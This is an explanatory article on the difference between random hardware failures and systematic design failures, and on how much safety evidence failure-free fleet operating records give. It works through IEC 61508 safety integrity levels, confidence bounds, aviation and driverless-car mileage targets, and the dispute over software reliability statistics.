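# Random and systematic failure, and how much safety evidence a fleet's operating record provides

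## Random failures, systematic failures and fleet records

Reliability engineers sort equipment failures into two kinds. A random hardware failure happens when one unit breaks through physical degradation, at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure results from a mistake in a product's design, manufacture or instructions, and since every copy has the mistake, every copy can fail in the same way. The distinction matters most when someone argues that a product is safe because thousands of copies have run for a long time without a serious failure. People make this argument about aircraft types, industrial controllers and operating systems, and developers of AI models can now make it based on billions of interactions. The strength of the argument depends on which kind of failure is in question.

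### One valve, two failures

Suppose a manufacturer sells 10,000 identical relief valves to chemical plants. Each valve sits on a reactor vessel, next to a temperature sensor and a controller. When the vessel gets too hot, the controller lets compressed air into the valve, the valve opens and the pressure in the vessel drops. Engineers call such a protective action a safety function.

The air pushes on a piston with a rubber seal, which wears over time. Once the seal leaks badly enough, the valve stays shut whatever the controller does. One seal may last four years and another ninety, because seals differ in thickness and in the heat and vibration they are exposed to. Suppose one seal wears out per 50 years of valve operation on average. Nobody can tell which valve will fail next, but 10,000 valves should have about 200 worn-out seals a year, and the yearly total will usually be within 30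 or so of that figure. A technician can restore the vessel's protection by fitting a new valve.

The same valves can also fail because of a design error. The controller stores a temperature limit for each liquid that a vessel may hold. For one solvent the limit should be 150 °C, but an engineer typed 170 at the design stage. No part has worn out and every valve works as built, but if a vessel of that solvent reaches 160 °C, the valve stays shut. A technician who suspects a broken valve and replaces it won't fix the problem, because the new valve has the same limit in its memory. The failure will recur whenever any vessel of the solvent passes 150 °C, in any plant, until someone corrects the limit in the design and in all 10,000 valves.

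### The definitions in IEC 61508

The standard definitions of random and systematic failure come from IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable parts. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it, and industry committees build their own standards on its framework. The current edition dates from 2010, and the next is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Ladkin (2018) quotes the 2010 definitions with all their notes in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers.

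Clause 3.6.5 defines a random hardware failure as one "occurring at a random time" that results from one or more degradation mechanisms in the hardware. A unit's many components degrade through different mechanisms at different rates, and manufacturing tolerances spread the failure times further. According to the first note, such equipment therefore fails at "predictable rates but at unpredictable (i.e. random) times". The 200 worn seals a year are an example.

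Under clause 3.6.6, a systematic failure is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or a similar factor can eliminate it. According to the notes to this clause, which fit the solvent limit closely, repair without modification will usually leave the cause in place. An engineer can also induce the failure by simulating its cause, here by feeding the controller a reading of 160 °C. The notes' examples of causes are all human errors, in the safety requirements, in the design, manufacture, installation or operation of the hardware, or in the design and implementation of the software.

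According to the second note to 3.6.5, engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures "with reasonable accuracy", but systematic failures "by their very nature, cannot be accurately predicted", because nobody can easily foresee the events that lead to them. Ladkin points out that, under the last note to 3.6.6, any failure of a safety-related system that is not a random hardware failure is systematic.

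It follows that all software failures are systematic. Programs do not wear out, so a program that fails on a given input will fail on that input every time, in every copy. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on the statistics of software failure, draws this conclusion from the notes. It also warns against concluding that statistics has no place in analysing software failures, because an input may well arrive by chance even if the program's response to it is fixed.

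Much of the confusion comes from the word "random". A statistician calls an event random when it has a probability and an uncertain outcome, and in that sense the day a vessel of solvent overheats is as random as the day a seal fails. The standard uses the word much more narrowly to mean, in Ladkin's words, "that your kit breaks".

The boundary between random and systematic failure is also not always sharp. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a reply on the same mailing list, Morgan (2018) calls the definition of random hardware failure incomplete and gives the example of a few stray photons that flip a bit in a computer's memory. The moment is unpredictable and the cause is physical, but nothing has degraded. In such a case, the useful test for reading a fleet's record is whether the other copies would have failed under the same conditions of use. They would not have failed because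 of a stray particle that hit one machine, so the event can be treated like the failure of a worn seal, however it is classified. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a white paper from the safety consultancy exida, reports that practitioners put the same failures into different classes.

### Faults and triggers

A systematic failure needs both a design fault, which is present in every copy, and a trigger, the input or condition that turns the fault into a failure. In the controller example, the fault is the 170 in its memory and the trigger is a vessel of the solvent passing 150 °C. A fault can sit in a product for decades if nothing triggers it.

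A second IEC definition of systematic failure, written by a different committee, focuses on what triggers the failure. The 2015 entry *systematic failure* in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines it as a failure that "consistently occurs under particular conditions of handling, storage or use". The entry cautions that some reproducible failures are not systematic. For instance, a seal will fail reproducibly if a technician soaks it in acid, though its design may be sound. An article in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of occupational health and safety, by a former chair of the IEC's working group on functional safety, lists a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition and a wrong signal from a sensor as typical triggers for control systems.

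Systematic failures are hard to forecast because of their triggers. Seals wear out at a rate that depends on rubber, heat and time, which engineers can measure on a test bench. The rate at which valves fail because of the wrong limit depends on how many plants use the solvent and how often their vessels overheat, and an engineer who does not know the limit is wrong has no reason to investigate either.

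### Two measures of failure and four levels

Engineers measure how often a safety function fails in one of two ways, depending on how often it has to act. A relief valve does nothing until a vessel overheats. Each such occasion is a demand, and the natural measure is the probability of failure per demand. A controller that keeps a motor under a speed limit works all the time, so the natural measure is the number of failures per hour. Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation*, which reproduces guidance from the IEC, puts the boundary at one demand a year. Engineers use failures per demand below it and failures per hour above it.

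IEC 61508 sets four bands of required reliability for each measure, called safety integrity levels (SILs). A risk analysis of the plant determines which level a safety function needs.

| SIL | Average probability of a dangerous failure per demand | Average frequency of dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
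| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The lower ends of the SIL 4 bands limit what anyone may claim for a single system to one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands or in a billion hours. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of Part 1 of the new edition, explains that these limits are the best that developers can currently achieve with relatively complex systems. One unit would have to run for more than 11,000 years to accumulate the 100 million hours that correspond to even the weakest SIL 4 claim.

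The word "dangerous" in the table also affects which failures count. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a temperature sensor that reports a spike where there is none. If the relief valve then fails to open, the safety function has failed, but no one was in danger, so the failure would not count towards what the standard calls software safety integrity. Anyone compiling a record must decide whether to count such an event, and two people who decide differently will report different failure rates for the same valves.

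Engineers calculate a figure for random failures, such as worn seals, from the failure rate and the time between tests. Plants regularly test whether each valve opens (a proof test), so a worn seal disables a valve only until the next test. If each valve has one worn seal per 50 years and is tested every month, it is out of action for an average of half a month in 50 years, or about 0.08% of the time. That is also the probability that the valve will fail to open when the vessel overheats, and it falls in the SIL 3 band.

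No comparable calculation exists for the solvent limit. A valve with the wrong limit is never out of action, and it passes every proof test that only checks whether it opens. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* makes the general argument that the standard's per-demand measure is an average of time out of action, so it is zero for software that restarts between demands, however often the software gives a wrong answer. That is a strict reading, since under a note to the definition, failures caused by the demand itself also count. Still, time out of action is different from the share of wrong responses, which is what people worried about a design fault want to learn from a fleet's record.

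Engineers therefore handle the two kinds of failure differently. According to exida, the committee behind the standard decided to include only random failures in the calculation of failure rates. To address systematic failures, the standard sets requirements for how people specify, design, check and document a system. The draft of the new edition states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The same sentence allows a function's numerical target to be treated as met if the developers have fulfilled all the requirements. So a SIL 3 certificate for the valve combines a calculated figure for parts that break, such as seals and electronics, with a judgement that the work was careful enough for SIL 3. Nobody has measured how often the controller's software gives a wrong response. Ladkin and Littlewood think developers should routinely demonstrate the software's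 reliability as well, but they know of very few cases in which anyone has done so to an assessor's satisfaction.

### The record of a fleet

Much of the appeal of operating records is that they seem to measure directly what the standard leaves to judgement. Assessors have told Ladkin and Littlewood of many developers who want to "put in the numbers" from past operation and conclude that their software is good for SIL 2, 3 or 4. In one scenario in their paper, a client has logs of about 100 million hours on an operating system, with no failure of the function in question. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that this approach generally does not work, because the conditions the arithmetic depends on are not met. Some standards do have rules for claims from past operation, under the name "proven in use".

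A fleet is the set of all units in service that share one design. For an AI model, it is all running copies of one version, which share the same trained parameters much as the valves share the same stored limits. (The draft of the new IEC 61508 covers some AI software if developers meet extra requirements, among other conditions.) Exposure is the amount of operation observed, measured in hours, flights, miles, demands or interactions. The choice of unit makes a great difference. The 10,000 valves together run for 87.6 million hours a year, but if each vessel overheats once in 20 years, they meet only 500 demands a year. For a function that acts on demand, the number of demands is the relevant measure.

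The number of failures also depends on the pattern of use, which is the relative frequency of the inputs and conditions that a system meets. The technical literature calls this the operational profile. Suppose that only ten of the 10,000 vessels hold the solvent, so that the fleet meets the trigger about once in two years. If a change in the price of chemicals leads the owners of another 990 vessels to switch to the solvent, the fleet meets the trigger about 50 times a year. The number of failures rises a hundredfold, although the valves and the fault are the same.

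A clean record is a stretch of exposure in which no relevant failure was recorded. Suppose that in a year before the switch, all 500 demands ended with an open valve, and none involved a vessel of the solvent. The year is informative about the seals, because 10,000 separate seals had the chance to wear out at a bad moment and none did. For the limits in the controllers, the same year amounts to 500 trials of a single design, all with liquids for which the limit is right. The manufacturer can truthfully report 87.6 million hours and 500 demands without a failure, but the valve will still be shut when the next vessel of solvent passes 150 °C. An assessor with only the manufacturer's figures cannot tell this fleet from one whose limits are all correct.

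## What a clean record shows when every hour counts

A clean record provides the most evidence if every hour in it is a separate observation, as informative as any other. That is plainly untrue of the solvent limit, but a calculation based on that assumption is still the best place to start, because it is short and gives an upper bound on what the record can support by itself. Corrections for dependence or changed conditions then lower that bound.

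### From no failures to an upper bound

Let λ be the failure rate per hour and T the hours of operation observed. If the rate is constant and separate time intervals are independent, the chance of no failures in T is the product of the chances of no failure in each of the short intervals that make it up. As the intervals get shorter, that product approaches exp(−λT). A system that averages one failure per million hours therefore has a 37% chance of running its first million hours without a failure, but only a 5% chance of running three million.

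An assessor knows the record but not the rate. She can ask how high the rate would have to be for a clean record to have had only a 5% chance. Setting exp(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, or about 3.0, so the rate is about 3/T. This is the upper bound at 95% confidence, because any higher rate would have made a clean record even less likely. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/T. After ten million clean hours, the upper bound is therefore about 3 failures per 10 million hours at 95% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

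The percentage describes the method, so an assessor who calculates bounds this way for many products will, in the long run, set the bound below the true rate for at most one in 20. Conventions differ on how much error to tolerate. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, notes that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires only 70% confidence. That cuts the multiplier from 3 to 1.2, so a car component needs less than half the clean hours to claim the same bound.

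### The exposure needed for each SIL

Ladkin and Littlewood apply the two multipliers to the SIL bands to calculate the clean exposure needed to show that a function meets the weakest requirement in each band.

| SIL | Clean demands, 95% | Clean demands, 99% | Clean hours, 95% | Clean hours, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million | 460 million |
| 3 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million | 46 million |
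| 2 | 300 | 460 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 | 30 | 46 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

A fleet of 10,000 units would collect the 300 million hours for SIL 4 in less than three and a half years. The relief valves would take much longer, since they meet only 500 demands a year. A clean year puts the upper bound at 3/500, or 0.6% per demand, which is in the SIL 2 band. SIL 3 would take six clean years, and SIL 4 would take sixty.

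Part 7 of IEC 61508 has a separate table that starts from the strictest figure in each band. On that basis, SIL 2 needs 30 million clean hours at 95% confidence, according to a post by Analog Devices, which is ten times the figure above. The stricter figure may be used, according to the post, because a component is only one part of a safety function and so should use up only a tenth of the failures allowed. The client with 100 million clean hours on an operating system has more than three times the hours needed for SIL 3 in the table above, but only a third of the hours needed from the stricter starting point, so the choice of table decides whether its record is long enough.

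A product also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is exactly at the SIL 3 limit of one failure in 10 million hours, it has a 5% chance of completing the required 30 million hours without a failure. If its true rate is ten times lower, the chance is 74%.

### Records that contain failures

Suppose a fleet has logged 10 million hours with 10 failures. The best estimate of the rate is one failure per million hours. The upper bound is again the rate at which a record this good, now meaning 10 failures or fewer, would have had a 5% chance. At that rate the fleet would average 17 failures in 10 million hours, so the upper bound is 1.7 per million hours, which is in the SIL 1 band. Ten million hours without a failure would have given an upper bound of 0.3 per million, which is in the SIL 2 band.

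Engineers usually get the multiplier from a table of the chi-squared distribution. For f failures, they halve the value for 2f + 2 degrees of freedom.

| Failures in the record | Multiplier at 95% | Multiplier at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 20.1 |

Dividing the multiplier by T gives the upper bound. One failure in an otherwise clean record raises the bound by more than 50%. After ten failures, the bound is only 1.7 times the best estimate, because ten events are enough to estimate a rate fairly well.

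Some engineers refuse to count systematic failures this way. They want the manufacturer to correct the fault and restart the record from zero. Analog Devices sees many problems with that approach, including that it is often hard to tell from a field report whether a failure was systematic.

### The chance of another clean stretch

Most people want to know how likely a fleet is to keep running without a failure, and the upper bound does not give that probability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated it in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate (the prior) and updates it on the evidence.

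They start from ignorance, with a prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible. Suppose the assessor then sees t₀ clean hours. Bayes' rule weights each rate by the chance that it would have produced this record, which is exp(−λt₀). High rates lose almost all their weight, because a clean record would have been a freak result under them. Scaled so that the weights add up to one, they become t₀·exp(−λt₀). For any given rate, the chance of surviving a further t hours is exp(−λt). Averaging that chance over the weighted rates gives

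t₀ / (t + t₀).

After 100 million hours without a failure, the chance of another 100 million clean hours is one half, and the chance of a further billion is 1 in 11. The median time to the next failure always equals the length of the clean record, so an assessor who wants a median of a billion hours needs a billion clean hours first.

Under the same prior, the probability that the true rate exceeds 3/t₀ is 5%, so the assessor can read the 95% bound as a probability about this particular product. The result depends on how the assessor represents ignorance. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative, gives more weight to low rates and makes the median time to the next failure three times the clean record. A median of a billion hours therefore requires about 330 million clean hours, which is easier, but not by enough to change the conclusion. Only an assessor with strong independent grounds for expecting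 a low rate can claim much more from the same record.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

The figure of a billion hours comes from civil aviation. European guidance for large aeroplanes, AMC 25.1309, limits the probability of any catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, to about one in a billion per flight hour. According to the guidance, serious accidents had historically happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators did not want new designs to do worse, so they allowed about one serious accident caused by systems per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided this allowance equally among them, giving each a limit of one per billion hours.

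Littlewood and Strigini explain the target in terms of a whole fleet. If 1,000 aircraft of one type fly for 30 years, the chance that any of them ever has such a failure is about 0.1. The fleet would fly about 100 million hours in total, or about 3,300 hours per aircraft per year.

No airline fleet can confirm the target from its own record. Suppose that all 1,000 aircraft retire after 30 years without a single catastrophic failure of the system. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 3 per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the target. A system that meets the target would be expected to produce this record, but a system with ten times the target failure rate would also have a 37% chance of producing it.

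### Why testing cannot establish such rates

If 30 years of service can't confirm that a system meets the target, testing before service is even less likely to. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long such testing would take. Their example was a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion, which means at most one failure per 10 billion hours on average. Testers running one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10 copies the wait is 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is still 114 years. Even then they would have seen only one failure, which is too few to estimate a rate with any precision. Fault-tolerant systems are also so expensive that developers can rarely test more than ten.

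Butler and Finelli then examined several ways around the problem. One is to use a reliability growth model, a statistical model that projects how reliable a program will become from the trend in its improvement as testers find and fix bugs. They fitted such a model to an experiment in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first correction to about 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

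Faster testing helps with some systems. If a function acts only once a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers could simulate enough demands in about 16 months. This could work for the software in a relief valve, which acts far less often. It does not work for flight controls, which process ten or more inputs every second and already use most of the computer's capacity. Testers also have to know the right answer to every test. Someone who checks the valve's controller against the designer's list of limits would accept the list's incorrect limit of 170 °C for the solvent and record a success each time the valve stayed shut at 160 °C.

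Developers can also have separate teams write three versions of the software and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, and the software runs once a second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the probability of failure could be as high as about 1% per hour. To show independence, testers would have to measure how often two versions fail together, and that rate has to be as low as the target for the whole system. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment at lower reliability levels, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict.

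They concluded that one must either settle for failure rates that testing can demonstrate, which they put at one failure per 10 million hours or higher, or stop expecting experiments to establish the rate. They found neither option appealing. Their argument is about the evidence for reliability, so it does not imply that any particular flight control system is less reliable than its makers believe.

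### How many miles a driverless fleet needs

The death rate of human drivers is a much easier target than the failure rates required of aircraft systems. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the 1.09 per 100 million miles on US roads in 2013. This is the 3/T rule with miles in place of hours. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015.

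More precise claims require many more miles. Estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles. If a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, a study needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the safety of their cars by test driving before release. The mileage is manageable for injuries, since 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate.

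Google's project has since become Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service. By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The total is growing by about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace the fleet would have passed 275 million miles in July. Most of these miles come from a service already open to the public, so other road users carried the risk while the evidence accumulated.

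The milestone's value as evidence depends on the number of deaths in those miles, but the published totals combine deaths with serious injuries. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55. That implies about three such crashes instead of an expected 58. Clubic adds that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. If none of the three was fatal, the upper bound on the death rate is 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost the same as the human rate in 2013. The bound rises to 1.75 with one death and 2.3 with two. The benchmark includes deaths in crashes that someone else caused, so the fleet's count must include them too.

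The benchmark has also moved. The US traffic death rate was 1.20 per 100 million miles in 2024, and 250 million miles without a death would be enough to show that a fleet matches that rate. At 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would still need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion miles.

The record provides much stronger evidence about ordinary injuries. El Español reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate implies about 180 such crashes, enough to estimate it to within about 15%. Waymo made this comparison itself, but according to Clubic, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, also found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile for Waymo over 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

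### What the arithmetic assumes

All these figures depend on the same few conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that an assessor must show that the conditions hold before using the formulas, and warn that this may not be easy.

A record of 10,000 valves running for a year can stand in for one valve running for 10,000 years only if the failure rate is constant. The failure rate of seals that wear out is not constant, so a year's record of new seals contains no information about ten-year-old seals. The failure rate of software can also change whenever its inputs change.

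The hours also have to be independent, because the formula multiplies their separate chances of success. For software, this requires among other things that nothing left in memory from one run can affect the next. If the hours partly repeat one another, the T in 3/T has to be the effective sample size, which can be a small fraction of the logged hours.

The system must stay the same throughout. Each design change starts a new T, unless someone can show that the change does not affect the failure in question. If developers updated the driving software during those 271 million miles, the total combines the records of different versions.

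Ladkin and Littlewood stress that the future pattern of use must be identical to the one in the record, not just similar. The valve fleet's 500 clean demands support a bound of 0.6% per demand only for plants that use the same liquids in the same proportions.

Finally, someone must have noticed and recorded every failure, including any hidden by another failure. If operators report only half of all failures, a log of T hours without a recorded failure supports a bound of 6/T rather than 3/T. Human-driver benchmarks have the same problem, because drivers do not report every crash to the police. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. Clubic reports that Waymo applies a 32% correction for unreported injury crashes to its human benchmark, so part of its advantage on injuries depends on that correction.

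## Whether operating hours say anything about design faults

The 3/T rule treats a worn seal and a wrong number in a controller's memory the same way. Many safety engineers think this is a mistake because software does not fail by chance. In their view, failure-free hours are evidence about parts that wear out but not about software. If they are right, the rule does not apply to design faults, however long the operating record.

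### The case against counting hours

Squair (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message to the safety engineers' mailing list, wrote that a thousand or a million hours of operation have "no bearing on demonstrating software safety". He imagined a program with a fatal fault that the testers missed and that nothing triggers in service, because conditions there are so close to those in the tests. The program could run for a thousand years without a problem and still contain the fault. Squair concluded that one hour of operation is as much evidence as a thousand in the same environment, although later the same day he allowed some room for arguments from past use.

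*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives examples of programs that break the usual calculation's assumption that a program has the same probability of success every time it runs. One program adds 1 to a counter on each run, and the counter can't hold a number above 65,535. An observer who has watched 65,535 correct runs would be very confident in the program, but on the next run the counter drops back to zero and the output is wrong. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run correctly for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fail the next day.

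Standards committees disagree too. According to DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, developing software to one of its levels does not imply a failure rate for it. IEC 61508 grades components by "systematic capability" instead of giving probabilities of systematic failure. The grade depends on the techniques that developers used, as Ladkin explained in *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020), and a component with a systematic capability of 3 can go into a SIL 3 function. Ladkin thinks the idea is broadly sound, because careful methods produce more trustworthy code, but he objects that developers only have to tick off techniques without explaining how or why they used them. Yet IEC 61508 also recommends statistical testing of software, and the table of failure-free hours in its Part 7 applies to software.

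### Why a deterministic program fails at random times

Ladkin (2015), in *Statistical Assessment of SW*, answered the argument from determinism with a short proof.

1. Take a program that always gives the same output for the same input. It is right on some inputs and wrong on others, and it returns to its starting state after each output, with no memory of earlier runs.
2. Suppose that the inputs arrive by chance, so each possible input has some probability of being the next one.
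3. The output depends only on the input, so the output also varies by chance.
4. Give each output a score of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The score depends only on the input too, so it also varies by chance, and it has a definite probability of being 0.

That probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the program gets wrong. The valve controller fails only when a vessel holding the solvent overheats. If ten of the 10,000 vessels hold the solvent, and all 10,000 are equally likely to overheat, one demand in 1,000 comes from a solvent vessel. The design fault alone therefore gives the valve a failure probability of 0.1% per demand, although the controller does nothing at random.

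The probability of failure depends on the pattern of use as much as on the program. Ladkin complains that IEC 61508 sets failure probabilities for safety functions without mentioning the distribution of inputs.

In *What do we know about software reliability?*, an earlier message in the same discussion as Ladkin's, Tudor (2020) denies that software has a reliability. He accepts that the UK nuclear industry uses statistical testing, but argues that the resulting numbers describe whole systems and not their software. Ladkin's proof can be used to reply that the relief valve can hardly ever open correctly if the software gives the wrong answer, so a limit on how often the function may fail also limits how often the software may fail.

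Ladkin knows of only one reasonable objection to the proof, that the inputs may not vary by chance. A locomotive runs on a fixed track, so its control system might seem to receive much the same inputs on every trip. He replies that the load, the wind and the position of ice on the rails vary in ways that nobody can predict in practice, and that the designer does not even know which route the locomotive will run on. The objection is stronger when someone chooses the inputs deliberately. An attacker who knows about the wrong limit could heat a vessel of the solvent to 160 °C, and the frequency of past overheating does not help predict when he will do it. Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, names hacking as a case in which probability no longer applies.

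### Programs with memory

The proof does not apply to Daniels and Tudor's counter, because the program stores the number of times it has run. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that they never defined what counts as one trial. An assessor has to define a trial first, and then show that every trial starts from the same state.

Many programs with memory can still qualify. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a safety function that reacts when a temperature rises too fast. It has to remember earlier readings, but an assessor can split it into one part that calculates the rate of rise and another that compares the rate with a limit. The second part needs no memory. If a program restarts at set times, the assessor can treat everything the program receives between two restarts as one long input.

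The choice of trial also settles a dispute about fleets. Daniels and Tudor argue that running a million copies for an hour each does not show that any copy will run for two hours. Ladkin sees no relevant difference between a million trials of one copy and one trial of each of a million copies. Suppose the counter counts seconds since the last restart and overflows after about 18 hours. If every copy restarts hourly, a million hours without failure are a million trials of a one-hour run. As Ladkin would expect, it makes no difference whether one copy or a million copies ran them. But the record is no evidence that a copy can run for a full day, which is Daniels and Tudor's point.

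Long inputs are a problem for the client with 100 million clean hours on an operating system. A trial runs from switching the system on to switching it off, and its input is everything the system receives in between, including the timing. Almost no such input will ever occur twice. Ladkin and Littlewood require exactly the same inputs to recur in future use and can't see how anyone could demonstrate this. That seems stricter than necessary, because past runs only have to be a fair sample of the mix from which future runs will come, just as a poll only needs a fair sample of voters. But the client still needs reasons to believe that the sample is fair, and a count of hours doesn't provide any.

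The leap-year program is a harder case because the date is one of its inputs and every future date is new. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, say that an assessor who fails to test a proper sample of the dates on which the program will run has made a textbook mistake. Ladkin adds that statistical models usually give no grounds for confidence about an input the software has never received. He recommends separating the part of the program that depends on the date and checking it by analysis. All three defend the statistics, but they also concede that failure-free operating hours provide little evidence about the date-dependent part of a program.

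### Where the method has worked

Reactor protection systems, which shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, fit the conditions well. A year may pass between demands, so one demand is unlikely to affect the next, and Littlewood and Strigini see good arguments that the failure probability stays roughly constant for some time. The software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000 because the station also had a separate hard-wired system. Statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the software-based system met this requirement. Daniels and Tudor themselves accept that the assumptions may hold for a simple software interlock without memory. The valve's controller is about as simple, since it compares a temperature with a stored limit.

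The method also works when some inputs are much more common than others. In *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, Ladkin (2015) refutes a reliability expert's claim that the figures for clean demands in IEC 61508 hold only if all inputs are equally likely. Ladkin imagines an urn with one ball for each past run, white if the output was correct and black if it was wrong. The chance of drawing a black ball depends only on the share of black balls, not on which inputs produced them. So 3,000 clean demands support an upper bound of 0.1% on the chance of failure per demand for any mix of inputs, as long as the mix stays the same.

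### Worn parts have causes too

The argument that a failure with a definite cause is unfit for statistics would apply to hardware as well. A seal wears out because of its thickness, the heat and the vibration, and someone who could measure all of these precisely enough might predict the day it fails. Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, an engineer's blog post, makes a similar point about chips. When a chip fails in a way that engineers would normally call random, a close examination may show that a wider track or denser metal at one spot would have prevented the failure, which makes it look like a design fault. The post concludes that the boundary between random and systematic failure may be unclear, but that engineers can still use IEC 61508 to deal with both.

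Schäbe describes a case that is both systematic and random. A designer makes a mechanical part too thin for its load, and copies of it break from fatigue. All the copies have the same design error, but each breaks at an unpredictable time. He says that even without wear, systematic failures happen at random times because their triggers do.

Schäbe nevertheless doubts that probability can cover all systematic failures. He gives the example of a device that cannot withstand the high voltage of a railway's power supply. It will fail as soon as it is exposed to that voltage, so the failure rate measured in the laboratory becomes irrelevant. This is a problem for hardware too, and it has the same cause as the leap-year failure, because in both cases the conditions changed after the rate was measured.

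### The rate in present use

Much of the disagreement comes from people asking different questions about the same record. An assessor may want to know how often a design will fail in its present use, whether it will be safe in new conditions, or whether another design by the same maker will be safe. Ladkin and Littlewood's method addresses present use, while Squair is mainly worried about new conditions.

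Clean hours count almost in full as evidence about the system's present use if the conditions for the calculation hold. Squair's claim that one hour is worth as much as a thousand would be true only if the assessor already knew that the fault's trigger never arises in that environment. She does not know that, and the clean hours are her evidence for it. If the trigger arises once per 100 hours on average, a program with the fault has a 99% chance of getting through one hour without failing, but only about 1 chance in 22,000 of getting through a thousand.

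A program whose fault is never triggered has a failure rate of zero in that use. The clean record in Squair's example, which he treats as misleading, is therefore an accurate guide for someone who will keep using the program in exactly the same way.

### Conditions the fleet has not met

Squair also asks whether 300 hours in one environment should count the same as 100 hours in each of three. Suppose a fault's trigger arises on average once per 50 hours, but only in cold weather. Three hundred hours in a warm place will never reveal the fault, while 100 hours in a cold one have an 86% chance of revealing it. A customer who will use the program only in the warm place should still prefer the 300 hours, but one who does not yet know where it will run should prefer the mixed record.

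Operating hours help little once conditions change, as the valve fleet shows. With the wrong limit and ten vessels of solvent, the fleet has a 5% chance of completing six years, or 3,000 demands, without a failure. If it does, and another 990 vessels then switch to the solvent, the valve will fail on 10% of demands, which is 100 times the upper bound from the record.

The old record is still useful after the switch, because nine in ten demands will involve the same liquids as before. The six failure-free years remain good evidence about those liquids, but they provide none about the solvent unless some of the 3,000 demands involved it. An assessor who wants to apply a record to a new use therefore has to compare the inputs in the two uses. Software reused from the Ariane 4 rocket failed on Ariane 5 because the new rocket's higher horizontal velocity produced a value too large for the software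 to handle.

### A different design from the same maker

Manufacturers often use the record of one product to argue that the next is safe. A million hours on one design can show that the maker got that design right, but as evidence about the next product they count as only one observation, because they all test the same piece of design work.

The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, shows how much such observations are worth. Let q be the probability that a design by this maker is sound, and suppose the assessor starts by treating all values of q as equally plausible. If n earlier designs were all sound, Bayes' rule weights each value by qⁿ. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are (n + 1)qⁿ, and the average of q under these weights is

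(n + 1) / (n + 2).

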